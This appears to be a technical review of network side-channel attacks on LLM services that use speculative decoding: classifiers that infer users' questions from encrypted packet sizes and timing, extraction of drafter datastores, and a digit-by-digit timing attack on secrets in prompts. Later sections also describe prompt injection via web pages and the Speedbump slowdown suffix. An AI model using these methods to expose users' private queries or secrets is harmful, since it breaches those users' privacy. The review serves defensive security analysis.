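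A short series of counts can already be distinctive. For the easy text in the earlier table, where a cycle yields one to five tokens with probabilities from 10% to 41%, the information in one count is

−Σ p × log₂ p ≈ 2.1 bits

Telling 50 equally likely questions apart takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so a few cycles could be enough if each question always produced the same answer. Because a model usually words its answer differently each time, the attack depends on how consistently the pattern repeats across these answers.

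Wei and colleagues checked this by sending each of 50 medical questions twice to a model with lookahead decoding. They compared the traces by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two traces have the same shape and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two traces of the same question scored between 0.9 and 1, while traces of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025), a separate group, also report that speculative decoding makes both the timing and the size of packets depend on the input.

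A large packet does not prove that guesses were accepted. In 2025, *NetEcho* found that the number of tokens per packet varied for DeepSeek and OpenAI, and attributed the variation to buffering.

### The older attack on token lengths

Packet sizes leaked information before anyone linked them to speculative decoding. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that an eavesdropper could partly reconstruct answers from the length of each token. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, an answer about Portugal sent the token "Port" in a 95-byte packet and "ug" in a 93-byte packet. Subtracting the 91-byte wrapper leaves the tokens' lengths, 4 and 2 letters.

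Many different sentences can fit the same series of lengths. Weiss and colleagues calculate that "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, has at least 795,600 grammatical completions. They therefore trained a language model to turn a series of lengths into likely text. The model learned the assistant's stock phrases from past GPT-4 answers, and it used each sentence it had guessed as context for the next.

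This attack accurately reconstructed 27% of the answers and inferred the topic of 53%. The 53% is for the opening of each answer, where stock phrases are most common, and the success rate over whole answers averaged 38%. On OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, the rate for openings was only 17.7%. Weiss and colleagues notified the affected companies in February 2024, and most fixed the problem within a month. Cloudflare, for example, added a string of random length to every message.

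The older attack needs packet sizes that reveal the length of each token. It tries to recover the text from those lengths, and it works without speculative decoding. The newer attack needs only a rough indication of how many tokens each cycle produced, which the attacker uses to pick the best match from a list of prompts they have already recorded. Speculation makes the older attack harder, because an observer who sees the combined size of several tokens cannot easily separate their lengths.

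Padding every token to the same length defeats the older attack but not the newer one, because the size of a packet then reveals exactly how many tokens it holds. Wei and colleagues tested this on two of their systems. With little randomness in the answers, the attack still identified the right question about 80% of the time when a small model wrote the drafts and 40% to 50% of the time with lookahead decoding. With more randomness, these rates fell to around 30% and 20%. To close this channel, a service has to hide the size of the whole packet.

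This test is the clearest evidence that speculation itself leaks information, because only the number of tokens could vary. But Wei and colleagues report no comparison with the same models running without speculation. A server that sends one unpadded token per packet exposes the length of every token, which might make an answer even easier to identify. So the experiments do not show whether turning on speculative decoding makes an unpadded service leak more or less.

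### Fifty medical questions

Wei and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that answers a fixed set of questions. They took 50 from a collection of medical conversations, such as "What causes Shingles?" and "Who is at highest risk for Diabetes?" They recorded up to 30 answers to each and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They tested it on five new answers to each question, 250 in total. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

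The results depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its tokens. At temperature T, the probability of a token x becomes

p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where p is its probability at a temperature of 1. In the earlier example, the target model gave "warm", "clear" and "cold" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.3, they become about 91%, 9% and 0.2%. The model then usually repeats the same wording, and so produces similar packets.

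The table gives the accuracy with 30 recorded answers per question. Every question in the second set began with "What are the symptoms of".

| System | Source of the drafts | Mixed questions, 0.3 | Mixed questions, 1.0 | Symptom questions, 0.3 | Symptom questions, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | External datastore | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 100% |
| BiLD | Separate small model | 74.4% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 63.6% |
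| LADE | Lookahead decoding | 91.6% | 61.2% | 90.8% | 60.4% |
| EAGLE | Small network attached to the target model | 77.6% | 24.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

The 95% figure that Wei and colleagues highlight for BiLD comes from the symptom questions. With mixed questions, the figure for BiLD was only 74.4% at the same temperature.

The attack worked even when all the questions had the same structure, so Wei and colleagues argue that it must depend on the questions' meaning. But answers about different diseases also contain different words, so a classifier could recognise the pattern produced by a particular wording rather than anything about the disease.

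The attacker needs few recordings for some systems. At a temperature of 0.8, five answers per question gave 91.2% accuracy with REST, compared with 53.6% for LADE and 28.4% for BiLD. As the number of candidate questions grew from 5 to 50, accuracy stayed above 99% for REST and between 40% and 60% for BiLD, but fell from 92% to 68% for LADE.

The method also worked on 50 questions about health, car and home insurance. Across temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 100% with REST, 37.6% to 91.6% with BiLD and 17.2% to 59.2% with LADE.

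Real users of a general chatbot would not limit themselves to 50 questions. The classifier always outputs one of the questions it was trained on, so it would assign a disease even to someone who asked for a recipe. Answer length may also have helped the classifier, since Carlini and Nasr limited it but Wei and colleagues do not describe doing so. An answer with an unusual number of packets could be easy to identify whatever the sizes of the packets.

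### Why retrieval leaks most

REST copies its guesses from a fixed datastore, so the same words lead to the same proposals. Whenever an answer reaches a stored phrase, the target model accepts a similar run of tokens and the server sends a similarly large packet. Wei and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to this stability and to REST's high acceptance rate.

Stock phrases can stay the same even when the sentences around them change, which may explain why a higher temperature made almost no difference to REST. Lookahead decoding is less stable because it builds its cache of guesses partly from randomly chosen tokens, so even identical answers can produce different patterns. EAGLE may be hard to fingerprint because its output was fairly steady from cycle to cycle in measurements by Liu and colleagues, which leaves fewer distinctive bursts than a copying drafter produces.

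The datastore in this experiment suited the model unusually well. It held 120,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and the target model, Vicuna 7B, was trained to chat on the same kind of data. A model whose style differed from its datastore might leak less. The other systems also used different target models, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 8 billion, so the differences in ranking may not be due to the drafter alone. A malicious customer can also use the bursts to extract the datastore's contents, because they show which phrases it contains.

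### Questions the attacker has not recorded

An attacker can rarely predict a user's exact words, so Wei and colleagues trained the classifier on the original 50 questions and tested it on versions that ChatGPT had reworded. For example, ChatGPT changed "What causes Corns & calluses?" to "Why do corns and calluses form?"

| System, at a temperature of 0.8 | Same wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
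| REST | 99.6% | 39.6% |
| BiLD | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| LADE | 68.0% | 18.8% |

The attack still did 9 to 20 times better than guessing, so part of the pattern survives a change of wording. But even with REST, it identified the wrong question about three times in five. At a temperature of 0.3, its accuracy against LADE fell from 91.6% to 16.8%, which suggests that most of its success there came from recognising nearly identical answers.

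In a harder test, the attacker did not know the list of questions. GPT-4o produced a list of 50 common diseases, and the attacker trained the classifier on questions about their symptoms. The victim still asked the original 50 questions. A guess counted as correct if a language model rated the guessed disease's symptoms as similar to those of the real one. Accuracy was 35% to 36% for REST and 23% to 25% for LADE and BiLD at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 6% for random guessing.

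Random guessing is a weak comparison. Wei and colleagues found that three or four diseases in the training list each shared symptoms with five or six diseases in the test. An attacker who always guessed one of those training diseases would score 10% to 12% without looking at traffic. Both lists also contain the question "What are the symptoms of Common cold?" and ask about the symptoms of heart failure in slightly different words. These few shared questions cannot account for the whole result, but they make the test of unfamiliar diseases less strict.

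An attacker who correctly guesses a disease with similar symptoms also learns less than one who identifies the question. For instance, they may learn that someone asked about a skin condition but not which one.

### Sizes and delays on a remote server

REST, BiLD and LADE ran locally, but EAGLE ran on the vLLM server, more than 1,500 miles from the client. Wei and colleagues captured the encrypted packets and tried to identify the 50 mixed questions, first from packet sizes and then from delays with their own version of Carlini and Nasr's timing attack. They also simulated a busy server.

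| Temperature | Packet sizes | Delays, no added load | Delays, simulated load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Packet sizes were far more useful than delays in this experiment. If each figure comes from 250 test answers, as in the other experiments, the last two results under load amount to six and seven correct guesses, compared with five expected by chance. But the comparison probably understates what delays can reveal.

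The modified server sent each token in its own packet, which should help a timing attack. This change also made the size attack depend on timing, because the attacker had to use the 55-millisecond window to decide which packet sizes to add together.

An attacker who ignored the sizes could have grouped the packets in the same way and counted the packets in each group. On this server, each count would equal the number of tokens in a cycle, barring grouping errors. In the tests with equalised token lengths, such counts alone identified the question 40% to 50% of the time with LADE and about 80% with BiLD. EAGLE might give a weaker signal, but the 14.4% may still be due more to how the timing attack processed the delays than to how much information they contained.

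The low figure also does not contradict the high accuracy that Carlini and Nasr reported, since their classifier chose between two prompts instead of 50. A classifier that picks the right prompt out of 50 in 14.4% of cases would pick it out of two about 78% of the time, assuming that the prompts' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the right prompt scores somewhat higher on average. Carlini and Nasr also had more training data, with 250 answers per prompt for GPT-3.5 compared with 30 here.

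The choice of classifier can matter as much as the signal. Wei and colleagues tried three classifiers on the same packet-size data from BiLD. Across the four temperatures, the random forest identified 34% to 74% of the questions, a Gaussian mixture model 14% to 51%, and a convolutional neural network only 5% to 12%. They attribute the neural network's poor results to the small training set. A timing attack with a poorly suited classifier could fail in the same way.

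The test under load is even weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues assumed that the time per cycle followed a standard log-normal distribution, instead of filling the server with other users' requests. This distribution has many short values and a few very long ones. In its textbook version, 95% of the cycles would take between one seventh of the median time and seven times the median. The classifier had learned from a quiet server, whereas a real attacker could also record answers when the service was busy. The number of packets in each burst would also remain visible despite longer pauses between cycles.

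The accuracy from packet sizes was identical with and without load at all four temperatures, which suggests that the simulation changed only the delays and not how packets were grouped. On a real network, congestion could spread the packets from one cycle over more than 55 milliseconds or push two cycles together, and either would distort the reconstructed sizes. Load can also change the answers, as Liu and colleagues found when they processed requests in larger batches. The claim that sizes are robust to delays is more convincing for a server that sends each cycle in a single packet, because the observer then does not need arrival times to separate the cycles.

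## How much of the leakage from commercial services comes from speculative decoding?

Nobody has measured how much of the leakage comes from speculative decoding. In the largest test on commercial services, from 2025, packet sizes revealed far more than delays did. For most of the models, speculative decoding probably cannot explain what the sizes revealed. On DeepSeek's service, however, the number of tokens that arrived together was a strong clue to the topic.

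### Signals that need no drafter

Suppose an eavesdropper's classifier can tell questions about money laundering from questions about plant cells. The answers differ in many ways besides how predictable they are. Those about money laundering may use longer words, run to more paragraphs or often open with the same sentence. Each of these differences changes the traffic, and the classifier's accuracy does not show which ones it relied on.

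| Source of the signal | What changes in the traffic | How a researcher can control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Token lengths | Packet sizes | Pad every token to the same length |
| Answer length | Number of packets, total time | Compare only the first part of each answer |
| Writing style | Order of large and small packets | Compare the same answers with and without speculation |
| Cached prompts | Wait before the first packet | Make every prompt unique from its first word |
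| Buffering | Tokens per packet, delays between packets | Keep the same buffer settings |
| Speculation | Tokens per cycle, visible in sizes or delays | Turn it off |

The attack by Wei and colleagues exceeded 90% accuracy only on research prototypes. Its best result on vLLM was 77.6%, on the researchers' own server. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) correctly classes the attack as traffic analysis, in which timing may play only a part, but wrongly reports over 90% accuracy "across production vLLM deployments".

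### Finding one topic among many

In November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, published the largest test of commercial services. They tested 28 models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral to see whether an eavesdropper could pick out one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, from other traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or had a language model write 100 versions of the target question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to each model they tested. For background, they sent 11,716 Quora questions on other subjects once each. They shuffled the two kinds together, which kept changes in server load from correlating with the topic, and set the temperature to 1.0. They then trained three types of classifier on packet sizes and delays, and tested them on 20 versions of the target question left out of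 the training data.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier flags. Flagging more conversations raises recall but usually lowers precision. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores roughly the share of targets in the data, which was about 46% here.

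The best classifier scored above 98% on 12 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives the number as 17, but its table lists 12.) The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected how the classifier would perform with 10,000 background conversations for every target conversation. For 17 models, it could find 20% of the target conversations with a projected precision of 100%, and for eight of those models it could find half at the same precision.

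These projections rest on a fairly small number of background questions. Precision depends on recall and on the false-alarm rate:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

For four models, precision at 50% recall was 10.5%, which corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 background questions. That is almost exactly a fifth of the 11,716 background questions, so the test set probably contained about 2,340 of them and the classifier raised one false alarm. If so, a precision of 100% means no false alarms in about 2,340 questions. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 1.5%. Microsoft cautions that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

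The target was also narrow. Many of the 100 versions ask whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers probably resemble one another. The classifier might raise more false alarms if the background included many questions about tax evasion or fraud.

### Timing alone and sizes alone

McDonald and Bar Or trained each of three classifiers on delays alone, on sizes alone and on both. The table shows the best classifier's result for each model, averaged over the 28 models.

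| Information used | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays alone | 72% | 57.6% | 85.4% |
| Sizes alone | 92% | 70.5% | 100% |
| Both | 93% | 71.2% | 99.9% |

Delays therefore carried some information, but adding them to the sizes raised the average by only about one point. The main exception was Claude 3 Haiku, for which delays and sizes each scored about 80% alone and 91.2% together. Delays alone also beat sizes alone on all three Gemini models. Haiku sent an estimated 6 tokens per message and the Gemini models 18 to 56, so packet sizes for all four models contained less detail about individual tokens.

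For 21 of the 28 models, the service sent about one token per message, so a packet's size reveals the length of one token, and accepted guesses affect only the delays. Speculation therefore probably cannot explain the high scores from sizes alone for these models, which include 10 of the 12 that scored above 98%. This is not conclusive, because McDonald and Bar Or estimated the average number of tokens per message from the number of characters, and some packets may have held more than one token.

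The scores from delays alone don't isolate the effect of speculation either. For most answers, the classifiers' input included the number of delays, which reveals the answer's length. Zhang and colleagues exploited length in their translation attack. Buffering also affects delays.

A better analysis might also extract more information from the delays. On both services that offered DeepSeek-R1, the classifier based on the language model BERT scored about 46% from delays, no better than guessing, while the best of the other classifiers scored 61% on one service and 65% on the other. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, all three classifiers improved with more training data.

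Temperature made no statistically significant difference to the attack on GPT-4o, but in the vLLM test by Wei and colleagues, a higher temperature sharply reduced accuracy. This suggests that the topic classifier used on GPT-4o did not rely on answers repeating an exact pattern of bursts, although recognising a topic is a different task from recognising one of 50 questions, as in the vLLM test.

All these results predate the protections that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced between August and October 2025, so they do not describe those companies' services today.

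### Token counts on DeepSeek and GPT-4o

*NetEcho* comes closest to isolating speculation on a live service. The researchers wrote medical prompts that described a patient's symptoms and asked which disease on a list fitted best. They tried to identify which of ten topics each conversation was about. One classifier received only the number of tokens in each group that arrived together, and another also received the average length of those tokens.

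| System | Token counts alone | Counts and lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 API | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o API | 11.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B on the researchers' vLLM server, with speculation | 76.5% | 87.4% |

DeepSeek used multi-token prediction, and most of its packets held one, two or three tokens, as expected from that design. Sending the same query twice gave similar token counts per packet. On the GPT-4o API, 98% of packets held exactly two tokens, so the counts revealed almost nothing about the topic, which random guessing would get right 10% of the time.

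Token lengths were enough to identify topics from GPT-4o with 73% accuracy, so a service can leak a topic without any visible sign of speculation. OpenAI could still have been using a drafter, because a server that regroups its tokens into pairs hides how many tokens each cycle produced. *NetEcho* notes that the GPT-4o result conflicts with earlier work by Soleimani and colleagues, and suggests that OpenAI may have optimised its streaming further or deliberately rearranged its packets.

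GPT-4o also provides a rough check on the effect of answer length. The length of a series of counts is available to the classifier along with the counts, yet the classifier did no better than chance on GPT-4o. If the length of DeepSeek's answers varied as little between topics as GPT-4o's, most of the 72.6% must come from the counts themselves. Multi-token prediction is the most likely cause, although buffering may have changed some of the groups.

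On DeepSeek's chatbot website, each token had its own packet, so an eavesdropper could recover the number of tokens per cycle by grouping packets that arrived close together. These counts gave 73.3% accuracy. In the test by McDonald and Bar Or, classifiers that received the raw delays from DeepSeek-V3 scored only 61%, against 46% for guessing. The tasks and scores are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that delays reveal more once an attacker converts them into token counts. The *NetEcho* figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reconstructed the counts from the readable text that the API returned, while a real eavesdropper would have to estimate them.

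These results still do not show how much DeepSeek's leakage would fall without multi-token prediction. The researchers measured how much accuracy improves when lengths are added to counts, but they did not measure the accuracy from lengths alone. If that were 93% on DeepSeek, turning off speculation would achieve very little, whereas at 75% it could help considerably.

A comparison between two other systems suggests that speculative decoding has a small effect on leakage when individual token lengths are visible. A chatbot built on GPT-4o, which passed tokens to the user one at a time, leaked the medical topic 92.0% of the time. A vLLM chatbot with speculation leaked it 91.6% of the time. But the two also used different models and tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speculation.

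### The 2026 benchmark

The September 2026 study *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* collected 60,000 interactions with ten open models. Its classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. The abstract also gives 76.7% accuracy for identifying the prompt's category, but the detailed results give 65.1% from all traffic and 67.4% from responses alone.

The researchers ran the models locally and do not state whether speculative decoding was on. They also could not separate generation time from serving and packet effects. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that encrypted traffic leaks information, but it does not estimate how much of the leakage comes from speculative decoding.

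It also shows that a classifier can easily succeed for reasons unrelated to speculative decoding. Using only the packets carrying the user's request, a classifier identified the category 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, largely because prompt lengths differed between categories. The median request for a summary took 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other five categories ranged from 78 to 283 bytes. An attack that uses traffic in both directions can therefore score well from the request alone.

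Something similar happened with model identification, where the smallest run of response packets was almost always the same size for a given model, and the ten models had eight different sizes between them. The researchers suspect that these sizes come from the serving software's own records, such as a message that ends the stream. If so, the clue identifies the system that serves the model and doesn't depend on how predictable the text is.

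Different signals can also contain the same information. In the response-only test of prompt categories, removing the delays reduced accuracy from 67.4% to 60.1%, and removing packet sizes reduced it to 59.0%. For model identification, removing the 28 timing measures did not change accuracy, although those measures alone gave 66.5%. Dividing a service's leakage into percentages for each cause would therefore be misleading. A better measure is how much the leakage would change if the provider turned speculation off.

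### The missing experiment

To answer that question, a researcher would run the same model on the same server with speculation on and then off. The prompts, network and load would stay the same, and the researcher would train a separate classifier for each setting. Speculation's effect would be

effect = accuracy with speculation − accuracy without speculation

The experiment would need at least two packet formats, because the effect could differ between them:

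| Packet format | Speculation off | Speculation on |
|---|---|---|
| One token per packet | Sizes reveal token lengths, and delays are fairly regular | The sizes are the same, but packets arrive in bursts |
| One cycle per packet | Same as above, because each cycle produces one token | Sizes roughly reveal the number of accepted guesses but hide individual token lengths |

Speculation mainly adds information in the first format, but in the second it also removes some, so there it could reduce leakage overall. The researcher could repeat the comparison with equal token lengths and answers cut to a fixed number of tokens, to see how much speculation reveals without the signals from token length and answer length.

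Always choosing the most probable token would keep the wording nearly identical in the two settings, though rounding could cause small differences. The researcher should also test higher temperatures, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use, and collect enough answers for differences in wording to average out.

A small effect requires a large test. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of test answers needed in each setting is

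n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 75% from 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need about 1,250 answers per setting. Wei and colleagues used 250 test answers. Repeated answers to one question are not fully independent, so the test should also include many different questions.

Searches found no published study that ran this experiment. Neither Carlini and Nasr nor Wei and colleagues tested their open models with ordinary decoding for comparison. The tools already exist, since Liu and colleagues have released their code for profiling several drafters in vLLM, although they studied speed rather than leakage.

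Only the provider can run the full experiment on a commercial service. The nearest substitute is a comparison of the three GPT-4 releases that Carlini and Nasr attacked, in which the attack's success rose with the speed gap between easy and hard prompts. But OpenAI changed both the model and how it was served, so the increase may have had several causes. A customer could also send the same request with and without OpenAI's Predicted Outputs feature and compare the traffic. This would show what leaks when the service checks the customer's own text, but if OpenAI also uses a hidden drafter, that drafter could be active both times.

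## What can an attacker learn or do by choosing part of the prompt?

An attacker who can add text to a user's prompt and time the answers can pick out the user's question from a list of 1,000, or learn the digits of a secret number in the prompt. Carlini and Nasr demonstrated both attacks in 2024, but only on open systems, and few real attackers could get this access. Two other attacks require less access. A customer can copy text out of a drafter's datastore, and someone who writes a web page could slow down a service that reads it.

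### How an attacker could get into this position

In the earlier example from Carlini and Nasr, a company's research tool resends a user's private question with different added text and times the answers. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database and deduces hidden data from small differences in its responses.

The example is somewhat strained, because a company that writes the software on the user's device could usually have it send back a copy of the question. Timing is useful only if something prevents this, such as an outside review of the software. The attacker must also be unable to read the answers. Otherwise, as Carlini and Nasr point out, the attacker could tell the model to repeat the secret.

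An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page or email that an AI assistant reads alongside private data, but would still need to watch the network to time the answer. These attacks also need many requests that combine the same secret with different instructions, and a page adds the same text every time.

### Identifying one question out of 1,000

For the repeated-query attack, Carlini and Nasr took 1,000 possible questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. They also chose 100 extra instructions, such as "speak like a pirate when answering". The attacker sends all 100,000 combinations of question and extra instruction to the service and records the delays in the first 100 tokens of each answer. For each extra instruction, the attacker then trains a classifier to predict the question from the delays.

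The victim's device then sends the unknown question with each of the 100 instructions, and the attacker combines the predictions. A natural way to do this is to give each candidate question i the score

score(i) = Σⱼ log P(delays in answer j | question i with instruction j)

and pick the question with the highest score.

Each answer may provide only weak evidence, but the evidence multiplies across answers. Suppose an answer favours the right question over a particular wrong one by an average factor of 1.2. After 20 answers the factor is 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38, which is too small for the right question to stand out reliably among 999 wrong ones. After 100 answers it is 1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83 million. This assumes the answers are independent, which is more reasonable than assuming that the delays within a single answer are.

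The attack identified the right question every time on all five data-dependent methods tested. Twenty instructions were enough when Carlini and Nasr ignored network delays.

The perfect score applies only to questions the attacker has already recorded. Accuracy would probably fall if the user worded the question differently, as it did in the packet-size attack by Wei and colleagues. The recordings are fairly cheap, since 100,000 answers of 100 tokens each would cost $100 at an illustrative $10 per million tokens. The attack itself is easier to notice. At 50 milliseconds per token, 100 answers of 100 tokens take more than eight minutes if the device requests them one after another, and the provider would have records of 100 requests where the user had asked one question.

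### Learning a secret number

An attacker can't record every possible phone number or credit card number in advance, so Carlini and Nasr asked about one digit at a time. Their prompts contained a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker added a yes-or-no question such as "Is the first digit in the number X?", where X was a digit.

The attack needs a question that the target model answers correctly and the drafter gets wrong. Suppose that the drafter always answers "no":

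| True answer | What the target model does with the drafted "no" | When the second token arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No | Accepts it | At once, because it comes from the same cycle |
| Yes | Replaces it with "yes" and discards the rest of the draft | After another full cycle |

The first token takes equally long whether the target model accepts or rejects the drafter's first token, so the attacker times the gap before the second. Suppose the drafter proposes five tokens at 5 milliseconds each and the target model takes 40 milliseconds to check them. If the target model rejects the drafter's first token, the second output token needs another round of drafting and checking, so the gap is about 65 milliseconds. If it accepts the first token, the gap is close to zero, even if it rejects the drafter's second token, because it then supplies its own in the same run.

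The plain question revealed the answer only 56.2% of the time, because both models usually got it right. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o reword the question, tested each version on 1,000 random numbers, kept the ten best and repeated this for ten rounds. The best version was harder to understand, and with it the drafter answered "no" every time while the target model was right 97% of the time. The attack's success rate rose to 97.2%.

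The target model in that test had 7 billion parameters and the drafter about 2 billion. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter drafter, the search found a question that worked 99.3% of the time. Each search cost about $0.20 in GPT-4o requests. However, the success rates seem to measure how often the two models disagreed as intended, and network noise could make the resulting delay harder to detect.

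One question tells the attacker only whether a digit is, say, 4. A three-digit number has nine possible first digits and ten possibilities for each of the others, so the attacker may need 29 questions. If each is right 97.2% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 29 are right is

0.972²⁹ ≈ 44%

The attacker could ask each question three times and take a majority vote. With independent errors, the vote would be right with probability

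0.972³ + 3 × 0.972² × 0.028 ≈ 99.8%

The chance of getting all 29 right would then rise to about 94%, at the cost of 87 requests.

The errors are probably not independent. The drafter always gives the same answer, so most errors must come from the target model giving wrong answers for particular numbers. If the server always picks the most probable token, the target model should make the same mistake each time, and the vote won't correct it. Random sampling would vary the answers, but a wrong answer that the model assigns high probability would still recur. Repetition is more useful against network noise, which changes from one trial to the next.

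Asking three different questions may work better than repeating one. Three of the published wordings succeeded 97.2%, 94.1% and 90.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote over them would be right 99.0% of the time, and independence is more plausible for different wordings than for one repeated question. The attacker also doesn't need to get every digit right. Carlini and Nasr suggest narrowing the possibilities to a few thousand and then using the repeated-query attack to find the right one.

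They also tried to construct the added text with a gradient-based search, which uses a model's internal calculations to estimate which replacement tokens would bring the text closer to a goal. This requires full access to both models. Response time doesn't change smoothly with the text, so they replaced it with a measure that does:

difficulty = P_target(y) − P_drafter(y)

Here y is the answer token, such as "yes", and each P is the probability that a model assigns to it. The search found suitable text for a small set of known prompts in under 30 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip, but it found nothing reliable for secret numbers. This failure is evidence that the search was too weak, not that systems are safe from this attack, because the rewording method had already found questions that worked.

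Carlini and Nasr tested the secret-number attack only on speculative decoding with a separate drafter. The attack depends on a gap in ability between the drafter and the target model, which may be smaller for a drafter such as EAGLE-3 that reads the target model's internal calculations. A reasoning model would be even harder to attack because it works through the question before answering. By the time it reaches "yes" or "no", the drafter can probably predict the answer from the reasoning.

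### Copying text out of a datastore

A customer who writes the whole prompt can try to recover the text in the datastore that a retrieval drafter copies from. Wei and colleagues tested this on REST. The customer can read the answer and see how many tokens arrived in each cycle. If a cycle produced five tokens, the first four must be in the datastore, because the target model supplied only the last one.

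Wei and colleagues used the same ShareGPT datastore as in their fingerprinting test. They tried three kinds of prompt and counted the different sequences they recovered:

| What the prompt asked for | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs containing common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuations of sequences already recovered | 35,000 | 200,000 |

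Asking for continuations worked best, probably because a recovered sequence is often part of a longer passage in the datastore.

The total of 200,000 sequences is less alarming than it sounds, partly because many of them may be very short. They average about 19 per second, and Wei and colleagues report leakage of more than 25 tokens per second. The target model must also accept every token, so the attack mostly recovers phrases the model was likely to write anyway. A burst on "as soon as possible" shows only that the phrase occurs somewhere in the datastore, and a patient's name would appear only if the prompt led the model to write it. The attack may therefore be better at confirming a guess than at finding unknown text.

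ShareGPT conversations are public, so the experiment exposed no secrets. The risk arises when a datastore holds company documents or customers' conversations. Services that draft with a small model or extra prediction heads have no datastore to copy from. For services that have one, Wei and colleagues recommend storing only public text in it and anonymising any personal details.

Some newer drafters draft from users' own text. *SuffixDecoding* (2024) describes a method that stores earlier prompts and answers, which suits AI agents that send many similar requests. Snowflake's *SuffixDecoding at Production Scale with Arctic Inference and vLLM* (2025) announces that the method has been added to vLLM, with a single shared store for answers to previous requests.

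vLLM's current documentation, *Suffix Decoding*, gives the store of earlier answers a default size of one million tokens, enough for 2,500 answers of 400 tokens. Any request can draft from this store, and the account-specific value that separates customers' prompt caches does not separate the stored answers. vLLM warns that the speed of an answer reveals how many drafted tokens were accepted, and tells operators to set the store's size to zero if requests must not influence each other.

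A customer might therefore be able to test whether someone else recently received an answer containing a particular phrase. This would be harder than the attack on REST, because suffix decoding also copies from the customer's own prompt and answer, which produces bursts unrelated to other users. The store can also affect the wording of answers. According to vLLM, a fixed random seed no longer guarantees the same answer, because the drafts depend on earlier requests, although the probabilities of the possible answers stay the same.

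### Slowing a service down

An attacker who knows that a service uses speculative decoding can also try to get the drafter's tokens rejected. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* calls timing leaks the mirror image of such attacks, because both exploit computing time that depends on the input. Older attacks on language models increased computation by making answers longer, whereas rejection attacks increase the computation per token, so they work even when an answer has already reached its maximum length.

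Speedbump, the attack by Jones and colleagues, adds a 20-token suffix to a document. In their example, a news publisher puts the suffix in an article to raise costs for any service that summarises it. The publisher doesn't need to control the service's instructions or see its traffic, so the access required is much easier to get than in the timing attacks.

The search for a suffix tries to reduce the expected number of accepted guesses per cycle. If rᵢ is the probability that the target model accepts guess i after accepting all the earlier ones, this number is

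r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …

The first guess's probability appears in every term, so it affects the sum most. With four guesses and a probability of 0.8 for each, the sum is 2.36. Halving the first probability reduces the sum to 1.18, while halving the fourth reduces it only to 2.16.

Jones and colleagues repeated their earlier measurements of seven drafters with the suffixes added. The version of Speedbump that needs only the drafter's proposals reduced the average speedup by 12.2% on code, 18.0% on school mathematics and 36.8% on news summaries. A 36.8% reduction would lower a speedup of 2 times to 1.26 times, so an answer that took 10 seconds would take almost 16.

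EAGLE-3 was affected most. On summaries, the target model had to run 3.2 times as often per token. With random sampling, EAGLE-3's speedup on the same task fell from 2.78 to 0.96 times, slightly slower than ordinary decoding. On code, several suffixes worked no better than 20 random tokens.

To build a suffix, the attacker needs full ("white-box") access to the target model and must know what the drafter proposes. Suffixes built for one drafter often worked on other drafters paired with the same target model. But they kept only 12% to 43% of their effect when Jones and colleagues moved them between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. Services that run well-known open models are therefore plausible targets, but the attack is unlikely to work on a closed model.

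Most of the slowdown came from changes in the answers. On summaries, a score for overlap with a reference summary fell by 47.7%. Jones and colleagues then penalised suffixes that changed the target model's output on mathematics problems. With this penalty, most of the attacks recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy, but their effect on accepted guesses shrank by 66% to 95%. Speedbump therefore seems to work mainly by making the target model write less predictable text.

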